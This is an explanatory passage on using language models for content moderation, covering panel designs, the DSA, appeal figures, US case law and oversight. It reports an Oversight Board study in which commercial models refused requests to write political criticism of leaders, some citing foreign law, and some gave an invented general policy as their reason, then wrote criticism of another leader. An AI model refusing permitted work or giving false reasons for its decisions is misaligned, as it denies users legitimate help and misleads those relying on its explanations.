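Some designs try to protect speech by assigning one agent to defend it, as in the five-agent panel of *Knowing When to Escalate*. If that agent always votes to keep a post, removing the post takes three of the other four votes. If those four are like the independent agents in the earlier voting example, the panel would wrongly remove 0.4% of acceptable posts and catch 82% of violations, compared with 0.9% and 94% if all five were like them. The platform could make the same kind of trade by raising its threshold, without paying for another agent. The public could also see and debate a threshold more easily than a vote fixed by the prompt.

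A more useful speech-protecting agent would change the panel's decisions mainly on acceptable posts. *Policy Over Purpose* shows how hard this is to achieve with an instruction. It added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. In a test on 300 posts containing slurs, this lowered the average score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, because the model had been flagging too much. The paper attributes the gain to generally lower scores and warns that the model may now miss more real attacks. The larger fall for reclaimed uses hints that the model can partly distinguish them from derogatory ones, but much of the effect was like raising the threshold.

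A narrower task might work better than a general instruction to defend speech. The agent could look for specific exceptions in the platform's policy, such as quotation, reporting, satire or reclaimed use, and cite the words in the post that support each one. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a rulebook, written with the help of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that contains an exception for "counter-speech condemning bigotry". That exception gives an agent a reason to keep the quoted slur that doesn't also apply to the politician's original remark.

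The platform can test the agent on pairs of posts that contain the same slur, one condemning it and one using it as an insult. If the agent votes to keep both about equally often, it is only adding a preset weight toward keeping posts. The platform should also test it on identical insults aimed at voters of opposing parties. Political personas tended to protect their own side, and an expression agent that votes to keep attacks on one party more often than attacks on the other would bias the panel toward one party.

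## Meeting legal duties and providing appeals

A platform mostly chooses its own models, panels and thresholds, but the law limits how it can treat users' posts. Those limits are much stricter in the European Union than in the United States. International human-rights law also includes a test for restricting speech, written for governments, that many people now apply to platforms.

### The human-rights test

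Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information and ideas. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets the three conditions in Article 19(3).

1. A law sets out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. The restriction serves a legitimate aim, which can be protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
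3. The restriction is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so the state can't use a harsh measure where a milder one would work.

The treaty binds only the states that joined it. ECNL explains that companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The principles are voluntary, so a user can't sue a platform for ignoring them. Meta has agreed to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, and the Board draws on human-rights law when it makes them.

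Suppose a model removes the hostel post under a rule against calls to exclude people because of their national origin. The first condition requires a clear rule, and Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that language models make this condition harder to meet. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast. A rule settles most questions in advance, while a standard leaves them to whoever enforces it. Facebook's hate-speech policy became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025, but Keydar and colleagues argue that a language model enforces even a detailed policy like a standard, because it in effect generates millions of tiny rules for particular contexts. Users can't read those rules, so they can't predict what the model will do with "send every one of them back".

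This is a legal argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the Bluesky results, in which Gemma and Qwen relied on different parts of the same policy. Human moderators are also hard to predict, but a platform can at least run a model on thousands of test posts before a rule takes effect. Publishing the borderline results as examples would make the rule clearer in practice.

The second condition, a legitimate aim, is easier to meet. Protecting the hostel's residents from violence or discrimination qualifies, though shielding a government from criticism does not. Most platform rules have some legitimate aim, so this condition will rarely decide a case.

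Necessity and proportionality are the hardest to establish. The platform would have to explain how the post is likely to harm the residents and why a label or reduced reach wouldn't be enough. If the post is a demand about asylum law, it is also political speech, which human-rights law protects especially strongly. The Oversight Board (2025) points out that judging whether a measure is the least intrusive one requires knowing how effective it is. It also says platforms should apply their measures equitably across languages and dialects.

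Proportionality also depends on how many mistakes the whole system makes. In the earlier example of one million posts, the low threshold removed about two acceptable posts for every violating one. That many mistakes might be tolerable for stopping credible threats, but they are hard to defend for insults.

The test makes people on each side state what harm they expect from the hostel post and why a milder action would fail, so others can challenge those claims. It doesn't settle whether the post is likely to lead to attacks.

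### The Digital Services Act

The EU has turned parts of this approach into binding duties for platforms. Four articles of its Digital Services Act (DSA) matter most here.

| Article | What the platform must do | What this means for the hostel post |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation methods in its terms, and enforce the terms objectively, proportionately and with due regard for fundamental rights | The platform must consider the speaker's freedom of expression as well as the residents' rights |
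| 17 | Give specific reasons for a removal, demotion or suspension, and disclose any use of automation | The speaker learns which rule the platform applied, whether a model was involved and how to appeal |
| 20 | Offer free internal appeals, supervised by qualified staff | A model can't decide the appeal alone |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with certified outside dispute bodies | The speaker can ask an independent body for a non-binding decision |

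Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to most small companies. They also protect people who report posts, so a resident who reported the hostel post could appeal if the platform left it up. Article 17 limits the secret demotion discussed earlier, except for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam.

Article 14 bears most directly on viewpoints. If a model applied the same rule more strictly to one side's posts, the platform would arguably not be enforcing that rule objectively. It is less clear how much proof a regulator or court would require.

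Article 20 bans fully automated decisions only for appeals, so a model can make the first decision alone. A reviewer who spends a few seconds approving whatever the model recommends might satisfy the article's wording without giving the user a real second judgement.

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, as it noted in a preliminary finding about scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, to X in December 2025. The breaches included a misleading paid checkmark and an inadequate archive of advertisements (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). X was not fined for removing posts or leaving them up.

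*EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that, in a case against Meta, the Commission made a set of the company's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. For example, users must be able to reach the reporting tool in no more than two clicks, down from 11 to 20.

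American officials have accused the EU of using the DSA to censor speech. In the first half of 2025, however, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to a Commission figure reported by Stieffatre for the news service Agence Europe. This counts against the accusation because it shows that few removals were direct responses to such reports. But it doesn't rule out indirect pressure, since a platform can write stricter terms to avoid trouble with regulators.

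### How often appeals succeed

Users win a large share of appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers internal appeals over the law's first two years. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The best outside figures come from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body.

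| Type of appeal | Period | Decided | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeals (Commission) | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal appeals (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1%, at least in part |
| Appeals Centre, after reviewing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

These are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case, and many who are wrongly moderated never appeal. Maynard also warns that TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the internal total, and that Google Search alone received 17.8 million complaints.

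The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of disputes about reported hate speech that the platforms had left up, but in only 45% of disputes about posts they had removed as hate speech. These figures do not necessarily show that platforms mostly err by removing too little. The first comes from 1,433 disputes and the second from 77, and organisations as well as individuals submit disputes, so the difference may reflect who uses the Centre as much as what platforms get wrong.

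In another 7,378 disputes, 72% of all its decisions, the Appeals Centre decided for the user by default because the platform didn't send the content. Counting these would raise the users' success rate from 59% to 88%, without any evidence that the platforms' decisions in these cases were wrong. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where more than 5,000 eligible disputes led to fewer than 150 decisions based on the content.

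Platforms sometimes give reasons for withholding content. YouTube argued in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, The Sun Malaysia reported. The Centre's independence can also be questioned because it began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. But the Centre often rules against Meta's platforms, which account for most of its eligible disputes.

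Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that the platform restores the post. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok acted in line with its recommendations in close to 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups would benefit if platforms took these bodies more seriously.

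### The First Amendment and Moody v. NetChoice

American users have no comparable general right to an appeal. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, but it does not stop a private company from removing a post. It also protects the company's own expression, which makes it hard for a state to force platforms to carry posts they want to remove.

*Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024, tested that protection. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted how platforms could treat political candidates and news organisations. The states compared platforms to telephone companies, which carry everyone's conversations without endorsing them. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, compared platforms to newspapers, whose editors choose what to print.

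The majority mostly accepted the newspaper comparison for curated feeds such as Facebook's. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything else the laws might cover, such as direct messages.

The ruling also left open whether a person has made an expressive choice when a language model determines what content is hateful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this question in a separate opinion, using the example of a platform whose owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. A platform that writes a detailed policy prompt and tests how the model applies it would have a better claim to have made such a choice than one that buys a ready-made filter and accepts its defaults.

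Courts have since applied *Moody* in different ways. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own expression, the platform can be liable for them. It allowed part of a lawsuit over a child's death to proceed despite Section 230, the law that generally shields websites from liability for users' posts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), another appeals court said that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works.

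The First Amendment can also limit transparency laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The United States may therefore be unable to legally require some of the disclosures that the EU requires.

### Government action against alleged censorship

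Since 2025, federal and state officials have used other means to challenge what they see as censorship of conservatives. In January 2025, Missouri's attorney general announced a plan to require large platforms to let users choose outside moderation services, a compulsory version of middleware. The next month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public for examples of platforms banning or demoting users for their opinions, and by August 2026 it was considering the lawsuit against YouTube mentioned earlier.

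Some federal measures target the models themselves. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A year later, the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Calvert (2026) calls the FTC's premise speculative. Neither measure deals directly with moderation, but a developer that changes a base model in response could also change how the model judges posts.

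Supporters of government action argue that a few companies control much of public debate, that users often can't tell when a platform has demoted them, and that a company that promises even-handed rules should have to keep that promise. Opponents reply that officials would end up deciding what counts as balanced, and that the threat of investigation could push platforms to favour the party in power. Their fear has some support, since in August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

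Government intervention is easiest to defend when a platform has broken its own promises, because the government doesn't have to define balance. If Meta promises everyone the same rules, matched pairs of posts and blind ratings of removed posts could test whether it keeps that promise. But an agency could still misuse a sound test for political ends by applying it only to platforms it dislikes.

Governments can also press platforms to remove speech. According to a Reuters headline listed by the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech in 2026, the US settled a social media censorship case on terms that bar agencies from threatening penalties. Whether officials press a platform to remove posts or to keep them up, their viewpoint could replace the platform's.

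### The Oversight Board and language models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) examined whether that kind of pressure could reach language models through their training. It tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about places with restrictive ones. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply, yet Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law.

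The study tested only writing, and a model that refuses to write a protest flyer might still leave one up when a user posts it. Testers could check this by giving a moderation model the same criticism of leaders from countries with restrictive laws and from countries with permissive ones. The Oversight Board also couldn't tell whether the refusals came from training data, later tuning or deliberate restrictions.

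The paper also reports that some models refused to write a flyer criticising a leader such as Xi Jinping because of a supposed general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote one criticising Donald Trump. This matters for appeals because, if a platform lets a model write the reasons that Article 17 requires, users could receive a confident explanation that has little to do with why the platform removed their post.

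In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a request for public comments published on 1 October, the Oversight Board asked how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should escalate posts, and how platforms should limit bias, explain decisions, handle appeals and run audits. The Board's report will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, which should make it better informed than most outside studies. However, other researchers may not be able to check all of its evidence.

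The Board has not published its conclusions on these questions. After Meta's March announcement, the Board's co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. They also wanted regular audits based on real performance, and independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions, as Aswad and colleagues wrote at the time. No other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by July, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, so its influence beyond Meta is uncertain.

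In its answer to the Board, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, stressed hatred that models might miss more than wrongful removals. One of its examples is a video celebrating the Holocaust that uses a juice-box emoji to mean "Jews", because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A reform that only made models more lenient could let more of these posts through.

### Where the recommendations differ

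Civil society groups broadly agree that platforms should disclose how they use automation, test it and offer real appeals. They disagree more about how much decision-making to leave to a model and what the law should require.

ECNL takes the strictest position on automated decisions. It wants models to sort simple cases, summarise trends or offer second opinions, while people make the final decisions. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, also want automation to help human moderators rather than replace them. But their article endorses the Santa Clara Principles, standards drawn up by civil society groups, which permit automated removals where a platform has high confidence in their accuracy. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings together companies, civil society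 groups, academics and investors, considers automation essential at scale.

| Organisation | Who should decide | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| ECNL | People make final decisions, with help from models | Require human oversight, appeals and human-rights impact assessments |
| EFF | Automation supports moderators, and people decide appeals | Don't mandate automation or dictate designs that favour particular expression |
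| GNI | Automation with continuous monitoring and user recourse | Oversee systems without dictating what happens to particular content |

ECNL would rely most heavily on regulation. EFF is more wary of it, but objects to laws that favour particular speech rather than to every procedural duty, so the two positions may be compatible. The Global Network Initiative's suggestions, which are not a formal policy, include publishing error rates and, where possible, moderation datasets.

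ECNL is also the only one of the three to recommend using several language models, which it presents as a way to avoid depending on one developer. That could reduce monoculture, but the evidence on shared errors suggests the benefit would be smaller than if the models made errors independently.

Requiring a person for every final decision would be impractical for a platform with hundreds of billions of posts, unless "final" covers only removals or contested cases. Appeals are more manageable. If each of the 45.3 million internal appeals in Maynard's total took two minutes, reviewing them would take about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 1,700 people working full time for six months. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,400 people. That is expensive but possible when spread across the world's largest platforms, so EFF's demand that people decide appeals seems realistic. Finding reviewers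 who know the right languages and communities would be harder than hiring enough people.

### An appeal that tests for a narrow viewpoint

An ordinary appeal can repeat the first mistake, because the same model given the hostel post with the same prompt will probably give the same answer. A better appeal would use a reviewer that tends to make different mistakes from that model.

Suppose the first model wrongly removed 300 posts whose authors appealed, and that each judge is wrong about 20% of posts. If $e$ is that error rate and $r$ is the correlation between the two judges' errors, the chance that the second judge corrects one of the first judge's mistakes is

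$$(1-e)(1-r)$$

The results in the next table are only illustrative because they use correlations that *SynthAVE* found in a product-labelling task, for judges from the same family and from different families.

| Second judge | Correlation | Mistakes corrected, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | 1 | 0 |
| A model from the same family | 0.53 | 113 |
| A model from a different family | 0.34 | 158 |
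| A fully independent judge | 0 | 240 |

Changing the model family corrects more mistakes but still leaves almost half uncorrected. A panel with varied prompts might raise considerations missing from the first model's decision, although its agents would share their base model's blind spots. Using a different model or a panel for appeals is still a proposal. Experiments have measured how similar models' errors are, but not whether such appeals correct more moderation decisions.

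A person who knows the relevant dialect, community or political dispute could catch mistakes that models share. According to EFF, leaked Meta documents showed that the company's filters for terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. A reviewer who relied on machine translation could easily repeat such errors. Platforms already use human reviewers for appeals, but matching their cultural knowledge to the post is a recommendation, and its benefits have not yet been measured.

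One knowledgeable person may not be enough to judge a contested post. In a case about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, Meta's automated systems flagged a video 45 times, and two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions. Policy experts decided that the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board later agreed. Appeals like this one could go to several reviewers with different views, as suggested earlier for escalated posts. Each should judge the post before seeing the model's decision, so that the decision doesn't sway them.

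The user needs to see the rule, the words that triggered it and the action the platform took. With that information, the person who wrote the hostel post could explain that "them" meant asylum seekers in general and that the post was a demand to the government. The reviewer might still reject the explanation, but would have to respond to it. A notice should also separate the rule the platform applied from any explanation a model wrote afterwards.

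User Rights provides the closest thing to a practical test of letting users explain themselves. It sends each user's explanation to the platform, which can change its decision before User Rights rules. Eder and colleagues report that 35.8% of completed cases ended with the platform changing its decision, but the share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. There was no comparison group without explanations, so some platforms may simply have corrected obvious mistakes when they had to look again.

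Platforms can also use reversals to find faults in the system. Eder and colleagues suggest using them to clarify policies, adjust thresholds and train moderators, but this requires care because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two political sides. Side A appeals 100 removals and wins 40, while side B appeals 500 and wins 100. A has the higher success rate and B has more reversals, but the platform can't tell from either figure which side had more posts wrongly removed. If it retrained its model on the reversals alone, most of the training examples would come from side B, which appealed more often.

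The platform could instead use appeals to find a possible problem and a random sample to measure it. If many successful appeals involve quoted slurs, for example, reviewers could check a random sample of removed posts that contain slurs, without knowing who wrote them. After changing the prompt or threshold, the platform could rerun its matched pairs to check that the correction hadn't shifted the mistakes to another group. It could then search for similar removed posts and restore the acceptable ones, including those by people who never appealed. Platforms have used the separate parts of this cycle, but the full cycle remains a proposal.
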